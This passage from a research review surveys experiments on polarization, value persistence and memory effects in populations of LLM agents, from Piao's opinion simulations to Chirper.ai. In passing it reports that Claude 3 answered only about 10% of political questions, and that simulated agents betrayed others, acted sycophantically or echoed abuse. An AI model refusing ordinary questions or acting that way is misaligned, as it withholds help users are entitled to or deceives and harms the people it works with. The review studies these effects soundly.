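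Runs at different temperatures support the same conclusion. Temperature controls how varied a model's answers are. At a temperature of 0.5 instead of the usual 1, agents changed only 1.32% of their links per round, less than half the usual rate, and clustering and polarization were both weaker. The agents also changed their opinions slightly less often, so the slower rate of link changes may not be the only reason for the weaker clustering and polarization.

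### The consistency check

In the original runs, the left-leaning camp was larger. To find out why, the researchers paired agents that already agreed and let one send the other a single message. Right-leaning agents sometimes switched to the left after hearing from another right-leaning agent, but left-leaning agents never switched to the right. This may reflect a default left-leaning stance. Some agents also contradicted their assigned opinions, including a neutral agent that wrote that it strongly supported the Democrats.

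In response, Piao and colleagues had each agent check that its message matched its opinion and that any change of opinion was plausible given what it had read. An agent that failed either check tried again, and it sat out that stage if it reached a retry limit. The checks reduced inconsistency by 9% to 52%, depending on the issue. The population still split, but now into camps of similar size. The researchers conclude that interaction, not the model's political bias, produces the polarization.

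The check may also have helped to keep the camps apart. It prompted agents to reconsider changes of opinion, and more than 60% of updates triggered at least one retry. If a jump from right to left is less likely to pass the check than a single step, the check acts as selective influence. It cannot have caused the split, because unchecked agents split too, but it may explain why the smaller camp did not shrink.

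### Why averaging does not explain the result

This study measures polarization as the average distance from neutral, which starts at 0.8. On gun control, only 0.4% of agents ended up neutral and the rest were at least one step away, so the average must have risen to at least 0.996. On the abortion ban, it must have reached at least 0.949. On party preference, the neutral share alone isn't enough to tell whether the average rose.

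The DW model cannot produce such a rise, because when two agents compromise, their total distance from neutral stays the same if they are on the same side of neutral and falls if they are on opposite sides. In an HK population with the same starting opinions, where everyone can hear everyone, all agents reach neutral after four updates if the bound is 1, and no opinions change if it is lower.

The agents also split, though more slowly, when 80% started neutral and none started at either extreme. Averaging would have drawn the few moderates into the neutral majority.

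Agents tended to become more extreme after hearing more extreme members of their own camp, as averaging predicts. Only 0.82% to 2.12% of agents became more extreme after hearing opponents, which averaging cannot produce. The main puzzle is why so many neutral agents took sides.

The prompt's wording may have contributed. Agents had to say whether they had been "persuaded to decide your tendency", and on party preference the neutral option was to have no tendency, so a model could read the question as a request to pick a side. But party preference was the issue on which most agents stayed neutral, so the wording is at best a partial explanation. The five labels also had no option between neutral and moderate, so agents may have rounded their views, but rounding should have moved them in both directions.

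The same procedure does not divide agents on every topic. When they discussed whether the Earth is flat, all of them strongly rejected the idea within ten rounds. Piao and colleagues take this as evidence that the system has no built-in tendency to polarize. But the agents would also agree if they already shared a strong default view, so the result is weak evidence about contested questions.

### Removing the filter after the split

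The researchers also tried to reduce polarization in a population that had already divided over party preference. They made one of five changes from round 35 to round 40 and compared the result with an unchanged population.

| Change | How it worked | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random partners | Software replaced each agent's chosen contacts | Small reduction, only in the right-leaning camp |
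| Moderate opponents only | Software blocked all other messages | Opinions shifted by about 2% |
| No selective exposure | Prompt told agents to seek out diverse partners | Main text and supplement disagree |
| No confirmation bias | Prompt told agents to be open to diverse opinions | Polarization fell by 11.8% |
| Neutral influencer | Every agent received neutral messages | Polarization fell by 8.8% |

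The main text says that telling agents to seek out diverse partners had a limited effect, but the supplement lists it as one of the two most effective changes. In both accounts, changing the network did less than the best of the other measures.

If filtering alone had kept the camps apart, random partners should have brought them together quickly. If each agent in two equal camps moves a tenth of the way toward the population's average every round, polarization falls by 41% in five rounds (1 − 0.9⁵). The actual effect was much smaller, which suggests that agents had begun to resist or discount opposing views, even though selection had helped the two camps form. Similarly, in the simulations by Sîrbu and her co-authors, a filter made a split permanent only when combined with a confidence bound.

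Piao and colleagues separated exposure from influence more directly in another experiment, on the abortion ban. They told agents about a made-up study that linked open-mindedness to success in life, and asked them to explain the link. This alone reduced polarization by only about 1%, which was not statistically significant. Most agents were still hearing mainly from their own side, so they had few opposing views to consider. When the agents also heard only opponents, polarization fell significantly, and by more than when they heard only opponents without being told about the study.

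Timing may also matter. In a separate experiment with 100 agents, adding neutral influencers lowered the final level of polarization by 28.2%, about three times the effect of adding one after the split. The populations differed in size, so the comparison is loose, but an operator who wants to prevent clusters would have reason to act before the population splits.

### Other models, recommenders and rewired ties

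Piao and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, ChatGLM and Llama-3. All three populations polarized, and their agents increasingly talked to allies. GPT-4o and ChatGLM leaned left, like GPT-3.5, while Llama-3 leaned right. The researchers dropped Claude 3 because it answered only about 10% of the political questions. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the agreement among them is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

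In other experiments, an algorithm chooses what agents read. Wang, Liu and co-authors, in *Decoding Echo Chambers* (2025), placed agents in several types of network and let a recommendation algorithm select their interactions. They compared the results with a bounded-confidence model and with an averaging model in which agents hold on to their initial opinions. These comparisons test whether language-model agents behave like the mathematical models, but they do not isolate the recommender's effect, which would require giving the same agents random recommendations.

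In *Language-Grounded Co-evolution of Opinions and Ties* (2026), Gu, Luo and colleagues let the language model change who follows whom. At each step, one user reads a few posts from its contacts or from recommendations, then writes a post. With a fixed probability, it also reviews its contacts and may drop one. In the simplest version, it then picks a replacement from five random strangers. The number of ties therefore stays roughly constant while the network changes.

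In one set of runs, users discussed COVID-19 vaccines, and most started near neutral. ChatGPT populations tended to split into opposing clusters, while Gemini populations moved toward agreement in favour of vaccines. Users in both could choose their contacts, so this freedom alone was not enough to divide a population. The researchers suggest that Gemini's training may have made it more positive about vaccines, in which case this shared leaning outweighed the effects of choosing contacts.

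This comparison varies the language model but not the rewiring, so it cannot show how much the choice of contacts contributed to ChatGPT's split. The missing condition is a run with a rewiring probability of zero. In simulations based on data from X and Bluesky, Gu and colleagues varied the probability and method of rewiring and found that both affected polarization and cohesion. That supports a role for selection, but more rewiring also means more new contacts. A better control would be to replace contacts equally often but at random.

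### Changing the design of an echo-chamber simulation

Results like these may depend on details the researchers considered unimportant. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* with 100 agents in a simulated social network. Each agent had a fixed stance on regulating advanced AI, from −2 to 2. For 15 rounds, active agents read posts from their neighbours and could post, repost, reply or do nothing. The main model was GPT-5.2, with 30 runs per condition.

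The researchers measured stance assortativity, the tendency of agents to interact with others of similar stance. It is 0 if stance makes no difference and 1 if agents interact only with others who share their stance exactly. They varied five features of the design:

- **Initial homophily.** Three starting networks, each slightly more segregated than the last, produced final assortativity of 0.142, 0.247 and 0.287.
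- **Who held the best-connected positions.** Interactions within a group made up 69.0% of the total when opponents of regulation held these positions and 75.9% when supporters did. Assortativity did not change significantly.
- **How often agents were active.** This had no significant effect.
- **How many past rounds they remembered.** This had no significant effect either.
- **How many posts they saw.** Raising the number from 5 to 10 increased assortativity from 0.247 to 0.277.

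Ye and colleagues point out that a more segregated network is a different social situation, so sensitivity to homophily is not a defect. It does limit the claim, because only the least segregated of the three networks had mostly cross-group interactions. Enlarging the feed slightly strengthened the echo chamber here, perhaps because agents had more like-minded posts to choose from. A larger feed therefore does not necessarily bring more contact with opponents.

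*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) extended the audit, and some results changed. The table shows how much each change altered assortativity in four models. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Change | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona as prose instead of bullet points | 0.194* | 0.002 | 0.035* | 0.023 |
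| Activity level | 0.068* | 0.103* | 0.108* | 0.107* |
| Length of memory | 0.009 | 0.063* | 0.080* | 0.092* |
| Number of posts shown | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.015* | 0.008 |

For GPT-5.2, activity now mattered and the number of posts did not, reversing both earlier findings. Conclusions about either feature therefore need more than one round of testing.

The largest effect came from rewriting each persona from bullet points into prose without changing the prompt's content, which lowered assortativity by 0.194 for GPT-5.2. In the earlier audit, moving from the least to the most segregated network changed assortativity by only 0.145. Across the two formats, the agents chose the same type of action, such as replying or reposting, 99.7% of the time, but they chose the same target only 55.1% of the time.

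Interaction between agents can also magnify such effects. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate, Ye and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the same strategic persona, written either as a paragraph or as a list. Against opponents that followed fixed rules, the format changed the cooperation rate by 27 percentage points on average. When two agents with the same format played each other, it changed the rate by 75 points. The effect also grew for Claude and Gemini but shrank for DeepSeek.

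Ye and colleagues accept the objection that every research method is sensitive to some choices, but argue that other fields have developed standard checks for this and that simulations with language models need their own. Their echo-chamber results cover only who interacts with whom. Because the agents' stances were frozen, agents could sort themselves into groups but could not come to agree or grow further apart in their views.

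### A review of 576 simulations

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, looked for more general flaws. The September 2026 version checks 576 simulations from 350 papers against six requirements. Agents should differ from one another, interact, remember, receive no instructions that produce the expected result, and be unable to tell what the study is testing. The researchers should also compare the outcome with human data. Only 14 simulations, or 2.4%, met all six requirements.

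The researchers showed the original instructions to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked them to infer the purpose. The models were right in 65.2% of cases overall and about 63% for simulations of polarization and echo chambers. Older models in a smaller pilot review were right in 50.8% of cases, so the problem may grow as models improve.

The six models also labeled 50.6% of the instructions as steering agents toward the result. This figure is less certain, because the models' labels agreed only moderately with those of human reviewers and often marked ordinary personality descriptions as steering.

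Guessing the purpose when asked does not prove that it changes an agent's behaviour. Reruns of five published experiments provide stronger evidence:

- In a study of fake news, 56% of agents believed the story when the prompt told them to show confirmation bias, and 33% did when Zhou and colleagues removed that line.
- In a study of friendships and enmities, the share of groups that fit a well-known theory of social balance fell from 61% to 34% when agents had to infer relationships from conversation.
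- In a chain of retold messages, accuracy dropped faster once the prompt no longer asked for it.
- Agents followed the majority less often when they had to work out its view from a discussion instead of reading a count.
- In a study of how networks grow, the main result survived. A few agents still attracted far more ties than the rest.

A partial rerun of the friendship study helps identify the cause. Adding conversation alone made almost no difference, but hiding the purpose lowered the share of balanced groups by about 26 percentage points.

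### Applying the criticisms

The reruns did not include the experiments by Piao, Wang or Gu. Some of the requirements also do not apply to research on AI agents. Zhou and colleagues exempt studies of how a collection of machines behaves that do not treat it as a model of human society. Piao's agents lacked human backgrounds, but that is not a flaw when the question is about AI agents. Steering and awareness still matter, because agents at work do not normally receive instructions written to study polarization.

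Piao and colleagues did not tell agents to prefer allies or reject opponents in their main runs, but they did in others. In one set, they assigned selective exposure or confirmation bias to some agents and found that polarization increased with the share of these agents. As with the fake-news prompt, this may show only that the model follows instructions. The same applies to the most effective intervention, which told agents to be open-minded. An operator might still find it useful, but it doesn't show how agents respond to opponents without such instructions.

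The formatting result is a more serious challenge to the main finding. Piao's agents formed their network by answering one question about whether they would enjoy talking further, and GPT-5.2's choice of whom to engage with changed with the format of the persona. GPT-3.5 may react differently, but we can't assume it is less sensitive to format.

Piao and colleagues varied the model, temperature, issue, population size, starting opinions and initial network. Polarization appeared throughout on political issues, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one setting. The runs do not show whether the same camps would form if the question about continuing the conversation were worded differently. Repeating the experiment with several wordings and random-partner controls would test whether the difference between chosen and random contact persists.

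The experiment by Gu and colleagues is more open to the criticism that its design steers the result, because users are asked to pick new contacts that align with their own past posts, which builds some clustering by opinion into the task. The researchers gave every model the same minimal prompts to limit the influence of wording, which also makes differences between models easier to interpret. They compared the simulated networks with three real datasets to test whether the networks look realistic. Neither step shows that agents would seek out similar contacts without being asked.

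Wang's design partly avoids this problem because a recommender selects whom each agent hears. The wording of a prompt cannot directly change that selection, although it can still change how the agent responds. An engineer can also switch the recommender off without changing any prompt. Comparing runs with and without the recommender would be closer to a test of retrieval software than an experiment that relies on agents to say whom they like interacting with.

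## Experiments on values and memory in agent populations

The experiments described so far mostly measured opinions on one issue at a time, such as gun control or the Ship of Theseus. A value is broader because it should affect an agent's views on many issues and its actions. Three claims about values need separate evidence: that agents keep the values researchers assign them, that contact with other agents changes those values, and that groups diverge because retrieval separates them. For example, if agents' values never changed, the population would keep any division it started with, but no filter could create a new one.

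### Measuring what agents say and what they choose

Researchers can give an agent a position on a scale from a human survey and check whether its arguments match that position. They can also ask it questions and have another language model score the answers, as Liu and colleagues did in ValueFlow. Or they can let the agent choose between actions.

The values a model states can differ from the values its actions suggest. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, compared the values that models stated with the actions they chose. The rate of agreement was mostly below 0.25 for GPT-3.5-turbo, and the highest rate, from GPT-4o-mini, was 0.653. Both models are now old. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a finding by Rozen and colleagues that how consistent a model's values appear depends strongly on how researchers elicit them.

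In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), researchers had models choose between actions with uncertain outcomes and inferred their preferences from those choices. The inferred preferences described the models' later actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did.

An agent's choices depend on its situation as well as its values. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) reports that giving web-browsing agents explicit values changed their decisions, but they were still highly sensitive to what stood out on the page. Two groups with the same values might therefore choose differently just because they retrieved different notes. To compare the groups' values, an experimenter has to show both the same material during the test.

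*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had 20 leading models from ten providers choose tasks and then carry them out. All 20 had similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks. This suggests that a population mixing models from several companies may start with less variety in values than one would expect, although task preferences are not moral values.

### Twelve hundred personas from a survey

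*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) reports the largest test of whether assigned values persist. The researchers built 1,238 personas from World Values Survey respondents in eight cultural regions. They used each respondent's answers to place the persona high, medium or low on two dimensions: traditional values (religion, family, authority) versus secular-rational ones (science, individual choice), and survival (economic and physical security) versus self-expression (autonomy, tolerance, trust). They also gave each persona a random communication style, which affected how persuasive and how receptive it was.

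The agents held 3,895 private conversations on 15 topics related to their occupations, such as water limits for farmers. They ran on GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Flash or Gemma-4-E4B, and each averaged about six conversations. At every turn, an agent estimated its partner's values, decided whether to adapt, maintain or defend its own stance, and considered whether to adopt any of the partner's values. A language model then summarized each conversation, including any change of stance and the likely effect on the agent's values. The agent's prompt in later conversations included these summaries.

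A separate model, Gemini-3-Flash, then judged each agent's values from what it had said. Atif and colleagues counted an agent as faithful if it expressed its assigned values in its first two conversations. Under the lenient count, an agent assigned to one side also counted as faithful if it took a balanced position. An agent counted as having drifted if its position over its whole history differed from its position in the first two conversations. All figures in the table are percentages of agents.

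| Measure | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful at the start, strict count | 44.2 | 44.6 | 32.1 |
| Faithful at the start, lenient count | 52.5 | 47.5 | 37.1 |
| Drifted later, strict count | 1.9 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Drifted later, lenient count | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Traditional and survival at the end (assigned: 10.3) | 18.4 | 37.2 | 39.2 |
| Balanced on both dimensions at the end (assigned: 19.8) | 13.0 | 7.7 | 6.6 |

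By the strict count, more than half of the agents did not express their assigned values at the start, whichever model they ran on. The low drift afterwards therefore doesn't show that assigned values persist, because most agents kept expressing something other than those values.

A persuasive style was the most consistent predictor of failure, multiplying the odds by about 3.3 for Gemini and Gemma and by 5 for GPT-4o. The researchers suspect that an instruction to persuade makes a model argue in whatever way seems most effective, even when that doesn't fit the persona.

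Demographic details may also reduce faithfulness. When Atif and colleagues removed them and left only the assigned values, strict faithfulness rose to 71% for GPT-4o and 68.3% for Gemini, but only to 39% for Gemma. This test used 82 personas chosen to cover all combinations of values evenly, so it had a smaller share of balanced personas than the main sample. Balanced personas were the most likely to fail, so their smaller share could explain part of the improvement. Drift was slightly higher in this test, but with 82 agents the increase reflects only a few cases, and GPT-4o's rate of 3.7%, for example, is three agents.

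The judge adds further uncertainty. On 40 conversations, its agreement with two human annotators was 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It agreed much better with one annotator (0.67) than with the other (0.35). Some of the apparent failures may be errors by the judge, and Atif and colleagues treat their percentages as approximate.

### How a population can shift when few agents drift

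The share of agents with traditional and survival values nearly quadrupled with Gemma, although few agents drifted. Drift is measured from the values an agent first expressed, while the population's shift is measured from the values the researchers assigned. For example, if 30 of 100 agents are instructed to hold a balanced position but always argue for security, starting with their first conversation, none of them has drifted, but the population has 30 more security-minded agents than the researchers intended.

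Among Gemma agents, the traditional and survival group grew by 28.9 percentage points, while only 6.4% of agents drifted. If the drift measure detected every agent that changed category, at least 22 points of that growth were already present in the first two conversations. The topics may have contributed, since retirement ages and unemployment benefits are easy to argue about in terms of economic security. But the topics can't be the only cause, because GPT-4o agents also discussed them and shifted much less.

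The low drift is also weaker evidence of stable values than it appears. The agents' prompt restated their assigned values in every conversation and told them that values are "deeply ingrained" and take repeated engagement to change. The judge rated an agent's early and overall positions in the same pass, and the early conversations made up about a third of the average history, both of which would make the two ratings more alike. The study had no version without memory, so it cannot show whether memory kept the values stable.

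Contact changed values far more in ValueFlow, but there each listener read the output of several agents, some of which the researchers had pushed toward one extreme. Random partners pull in different directions, so their effects may cancel out. *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026) cites two other studies in which interaction created differences. In one, initially identical agents developed distinct behaviour and personalities through group conversation. In the other, agents formed new stances that overrode their preset identities and redrew the boundaries between communities.

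Atif and colleagues paired agents at random across cultures. Agents could not seek out like-minded partners, and no software selected such partners for them, so the study cannot show what filtering does. A test of filtering would need to compare this unfiltered condition with a filtered one.

### What different values do to a community

*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) tested whether values change group behaviour in communities of 25 GPT-4o agents. Each day, every agent chose one of three factories to work in and received an equal share of its output. Each agent had to consume about one unit of resources a day or leave the community. Together, the factories could initially produce at most 25 units a day, barely enough for everyone. Agents could also send messages, give resources away, attack others or add new members.

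The researchers used prompts to strengthen or remove one of the ten basic values in Schwartz's theory, then tracked the population. Removing benevolence or security quickly led to collapse, and strengthening power or stimulation kept the population low. Changing conformity made almost no difference. Removing tradition produced a short boom before the population settled.

They also estimated how far a community could shrink from its stable size before it tended to collapse. The margin was about 19 agents with unchanged values and about 5 without benevolence. Outcomes shifted abruptly when about a quarter of the agents lacked benevolence, or when about three quarters had a stronger desire for power. A minority of agents with unusual values can therefore affect a whole community, whether or not those agents form a cluster.

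Some of the changes in behaviour follow almost directly from the prompts. Agents told to value power betrayed others more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between the prompt and the frequency of betrayal. Less obviously, benevolence correlated with more sycophancy (0.79), and tradition with more cooperation (0.93). GPT-5 identified these behaviours in the agents' logs, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it may share biases with the agents it judged.

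The collapses are harder to dismiss as agents following instructions, because no prompt told the community to collapse. But they depend on scarcity in an environment the researchers designed as a stress test, and a richer community might survive without benevolence. The researchers also fixed each agent's values, so the experiment shows that values can change group behaviour, but not that groups develop different values on their own.

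### What memory preserves

An agent's memory can hold much of what distinguishes it from other agents. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran the same world of 50 agents ten times. The agents ran on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, had no task, wrote their own memories and decided whom to contact.

The researchers then gave copies of twenty ordinary agents either the persona or the memories of a strongly authoritarian agent. Either change moved an agent's scores on a set of personality tests about 60% of the way toward the authoritarian agent's scores. In a separate test, two agents exchanged memories and conversation histories before the world restarted. From its next turn, each behaved like the agent whose history it had received.

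All twenty transplants used the same authoritarian donor, and the tests measured personality rather than values. Even so, the result suggests that differences between agents can persist after a change of persona if the agents keep their memories, and that clearing the memories could remove much of the difference.

An agent can also strengthen a memory by repeatedly retrieving a note and writing its content back into the store. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) reports that the copies come to look like independent evidence. In four memory systems, the effect lasted through a correction and 30 further queries that did not reinforce the note. Reading a note without writing it back did not cause the effect. An agent that keeps restating its own position could fill its search results with copies of that position in this way. However, the researchers planted the original notes,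 so they did not measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026) tested how memory affects polarization. They rebuilt the echo-chamber simulation of Wang and co-authors, moved it to a Twitter-like platform, and varied two features of the agents. Some agents had a memory that summarized recent experience and consolidated it into a long-term record, while others had a simpler one. Some also received a reminder of their own previous opinion. They measured polarization as the variance of beliefs, and the table shows averages over five runs with GPT-4o-mini.

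| Memory | Reminder of own opinion | Final polarization | Correlation with neighbours' beliefs | Average change in belief per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidating | Yes | 2.990 | 0.411 | 0.100 |
| Consolidating | No | 2.695 | 0.295 | 0.238 |
| Simple | Yes | 2.641 | 0.193 | 0.124 |
| Simple | No | 2.391 | 0.120 | 0.195 |

Polarization started at 2.132 in every case. Replacing the consolidating memory with the simple one reduced the increase in polarization by 41%, removing the reminder reduced it by 34%, and doing both reduced it by 70%. Sarangi and colleagues suggest that consolidation turns repeated experiences into a coherent story about oneself, which makes later answers more consistent and more extreme.

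The effect depends on the model. When Qwen3.5-4B agents had the reminder, polarization was 2.605 with the consolidating memory and 2.437 with the simple memory, but the agents' beliefs did not come to match those of their neighbours. Without the reminder, Qwen agents with a consolidating memory changed their beliefs by 0.501 per step, the most of any agents in the study. The experiment does not show that memory makes divisions last, because the researchers did not clear the memories or open up the network afterwards to see whether the agents came back together.

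Longer memories can preserve differences or break groups apart, depending on the task. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) had 16 agents on fixed networks try to match each other's choice of letter. Agents that remembered their last ten encounters kept more rival letters in use than agents that remembered two. In networks without tight local groups, the longer memory reduced the share of successful matches from 99.6% to 85.2%, probably because it preserved outdated information.

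In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026), agents moved around a plane and played the Prisoner's Dilemma with those nearby. Without memory, they formed stable cooperative clusters. With longer memory, the clusters repeatedly formed and collapsed, and with still longer memory they gave way to scattered defection. The agents also interpreted their past encounters more and more negatively. Both studies used Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the model alone does not explain their different results. An agent has a reason to stay with its group if it remembers successful matches, and to leave if it remembers betrayals.

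### Narrower answers from each agent

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined how memory affects a single assistant in *MemBubble*. They built 1,000 test cases from real conversations, each with a long history that revealed one preference and a new question on a related subject. For example, the history might show that a user prefers Python for one kind of program, and the question might ask which language to use for a quite different job. Python would be a reasonable answer, but so would several other languages.

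Each of six models answered every question ten times. A judge grouped answers that were equivalent for the user's purposes, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the share of answers in group j. Ten answers split evenly between two groups have an entropy of 1, a split of nine to one gives 0.47, and ten equivalent answers give 0.

Across five memory systems, entropy was 34.7% lower on average than when the model received the full history. The full history contains the same preference, yet it hardly reduced diversity compared with no history. With GPT-6-Sol, entropy was 1.46 without memory, 1.39 with the full history and 0.67 with the memory system mem0. The drop in diversity therefore seems to come from how the systems extract and select information, rather than from the model's knowledge of the preference.

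Retrieving more past sessions reduced the loss of variety only modestly. In a simple retrieval system, memory lowered the number of distinct answers out of ten by 1.27 when the system returned one session and by 0.88 when it returned twenty. Asking the model for varied answers or raising its temperature did not eliminate the loss either.

Tan and colleagues measured the variety of answers within each case, with fixed histories and no interaction between agents, so their result does not show whether memory drives agents apart or makes them more alike. Suppose two agents each recommend privacy half the time and safety half the time. If their memories differ, one may come to recommend privacy nine times out of ten and the other safety nine times out of ten. Each agent's entropy falls from 1 to 0.47 as they move apart. If both instead find the same note in favour of privacy in a shared store,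 and both come to recommend privacy nine times out of ten, their entropy falls by the same amount, but they agree more often than before.

Memory may even preserve variety in meaning among interacting agents. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found that removing retrieval memory from groups of GPT-4-mini agents made their vocabulary more varied but the meaning of their messages less varied. Separate runs also became more alike in meaning. The comparison used only three runs per condition, but it suggests that isolated groups can differ more when they have memories to build on.

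Whether a study finds differences between agents can also depend on which of their outputs it examines. *OpenLife* (2026) followed six agents for several months. The work they produced on their own became easier to tell apart, but their messages in a shared chat remained almost indistinguishable, so a study of conversations alone would have missed the differences. The researchers changed the setup during the run and could not separate the effects of those changes from the agents' own development.

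### The search for a direct test of retrieval

A direct test would change only what agents retrieve and then measure whether groups' values diverge. No published experiment appears to have done this. Sarangi and colleagues came closest in another part of their work, where they kept the network and the agents fixed and changed only which neighbours' opinions the agents saw. Polarization again started at 2.132.

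| Opinions shown | Final polarization | Correlation with neighbours' beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 2.722 | 0.382 |
| Random | 2.431 | 0.447 |
| Opposing | 1.796 | 0.412 |

Showing agents opinions similar to their own increased polarization, but about half of the increase also occurred when the opinions were chosen at random, so some other feature of the simulation must have produced that half. Agents' beliefs matched their neighbours' beliefs no better when they saw similar opinions than when they saw random ones. This does not rule out clusters, because an agent that sees only like-minded neighbours can remain very different from the other agents.

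The experiment is good evidence that filtering can affect beliefs, at least in GPT-4o-mini. It is weaker evidence about value clusters because the agents reported beliefs, not values, and the researchers measured variance, which can rise without the agents splitting into separate groups. The software also matched agents by belief rather than by text.

It is also unclear whether agents would separate by values if they chose their own contacts. In *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust*, Sakamoto, Uchida and Ishiguro (2025) found that pairs of agents with similar values reported more trust and closeness on questionnaires after a conversation. But in Alisch and colleagues' simulated worlds, similarity of personality did not predict which pairs kept talking. Pairs were more likely to last if both agents expressed similar and unusually strong emotions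 or traits when they first met. Alisch and colleagues suggest that agents choose by similarity when researchers give them a list of candidates with labelled attributes, but rely on the conversation when they meet freely. A retrieval system resembles the list because it ranks the candidates before the agent reads any of them.

A direct test could combine existing methods. An experimenter could take personas like those of Atif and colleagues, state their values only once at the start, and give two copies of the population the same shared store of notes. One copy would retrieve the most similar notes and the other an equal number of random ones. The experimenter would then give all agents the same choices and the same information. If the population with similarity-based retrieval split further apart, the experimenter could exchange the two retrieval rules and see whether the gap closed. Swapping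 memories between the groups, as Alisch and colleagues did with individual agents, would show how much of the remaining difference came from the notes.

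## Observation of platforms populated by AI agents

Chirper.ai and Moltbook are public websites where the accounts belong to language-model agents rather than people. Researchers can observe tens of thousands of agents on these sites, and on Chirper.ai they can follow them for a full year. But they cannot choose which agents read each other's posts, or rerun the year without the recommendation software. This makes it hard to tell whether similar agents became alike through contact or were already alike before they met.

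### Communities on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai, a platform resembling X, opened in April 2023. A person writes a short description of a character, and the platform's software runs the account, which can post, reply, like, dislike and follow. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour*, He, Wallis and colleagues (2024) studied 33,299 of these chatbots during the first 28 days, when most ran on GPT-3.5. They linked two chatbots whenever one followed, liked, disliked or mentioned the other, then used an algorithm to search for groups with many links among their members and few to other chatbots.

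By day 28 it found three communities, of 19,775, 11,894 and 1,630 chatbots. These closely matched the languages the chatbots posted in, with an association of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. The search function may explain part of this. Chatbots could search for posts with one or two words, and an English word mostly finds English posts, so chatbots would separate by language even if none preferred its own.

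Among the 17,746 chatbots that mainly used English, there were five communities on day 28. A chatbot's posts were closer to its community's average than to the average of all English posts, but only by about a third of a standard deviation. The correlation between how often two chatbots engaged with each other and how much their posts differed was −0.013. Nearly all of the 157 million possible pairs never engaged, which keeps the correlation small even if the pairs that did engage were noticeably more alike.

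The feed allowed contact between groups. Each chatbot saw 20 posts drawn at random from a pool of up to 50, which held up to ten each from its search results, posts that mentioned it, accounts it followed, popular posts and random posts. When the pool was full, an average of four of the 20 came from the random posts.

*Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared 65,856 Chirper agents with users of Mastodon, a similar network for people. On average, agents disclosed personal details in 42% of their posts and people in 23%. Details such as age, education and location tended to come from the description that the agent's creator had written. Two agents with similar descriptions may therefore post similar things without interacting.

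About 76% of the Chirper agents belonged to one group in which a chain of follow links led from any member to any other. A complete lack of contact therefore cannot explain lasting differences within that group. Agents also reacted to what they read. Abusive posts drew more than eight times the usual share of abusive comments, largely because agents repeated the abuse in their replies. But repeating abuse in a reply does not show that an agent's later posts change.

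### Choosing similar contacts or becoming similar

Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, looked for lasting change in 7 million English posts by 32,000 Chirper agents, written between April 2023 and May 2024. They averaged the embeddings of each agent's posts and measured the cosine similarity between these averages. Agents in the same follow community were 1.22 times as similar as agents from different communities. The ratio alone does not determine how similar they were, since 0.61 against 0.5 and 0.061 against 0.05 both give 1.22.

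To find out whether similarity came before following, Hashemi and Macy examined agents at the time they followed an account. On average, agents were 1.91 times as similar to the accounts they followed as to other accounts. The paper describes this as a 1.91 times greater tendency to follow similar accounts, but the figure is a ratio of similarities, not of probabilities. It is also unclear whether the averages used only posts written before the agent followed the account. If they included later posts, agents that became similar afterwards would seem to have been similar from the start.

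Hashemi and Macy then tested for influence by tracking the similarity of linked agents over time. It rose about sixfold in the year after they linked, even among the 4,805 agents without a description. But the paper gives no comparable figure for agents that never linked, and the platform itself was changing. In July 2023, *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023) named ChatGPT as the model behind Chirper, and around that month the operators moved to open-source models. The posts also became easier for AI-text detectors to recognize over time. If the newer models wrote in a more uniform style, even agents that had never interacted would have grown more alike. Hashemi and Macy call their work descriptive rather than causal.

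Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) achieve a better separation in *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, although they studied gendered language, not values. GPT-4o-mini scored the weekly posts of 20,080 Chirper agents from 0 (most masculine) to 100 (most feminine). To measure selection, the researchers modelled the chance of a new follow link between two agents. In the first eight weeks, a one-standard-deviation increase in the difference between the agents' scores lowered the odds of a link by 17.5%. The effect then vanished, reversed slightly in weeks 17 to 32, and returned towards the end of the year.

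For influence they used a second model:

Xᵢ(t) − Xᵢ(t−1) = φ · Xᵢ(t−1) + γ · Fᵢ(t−1) + αᵢ + τ(t) + random error

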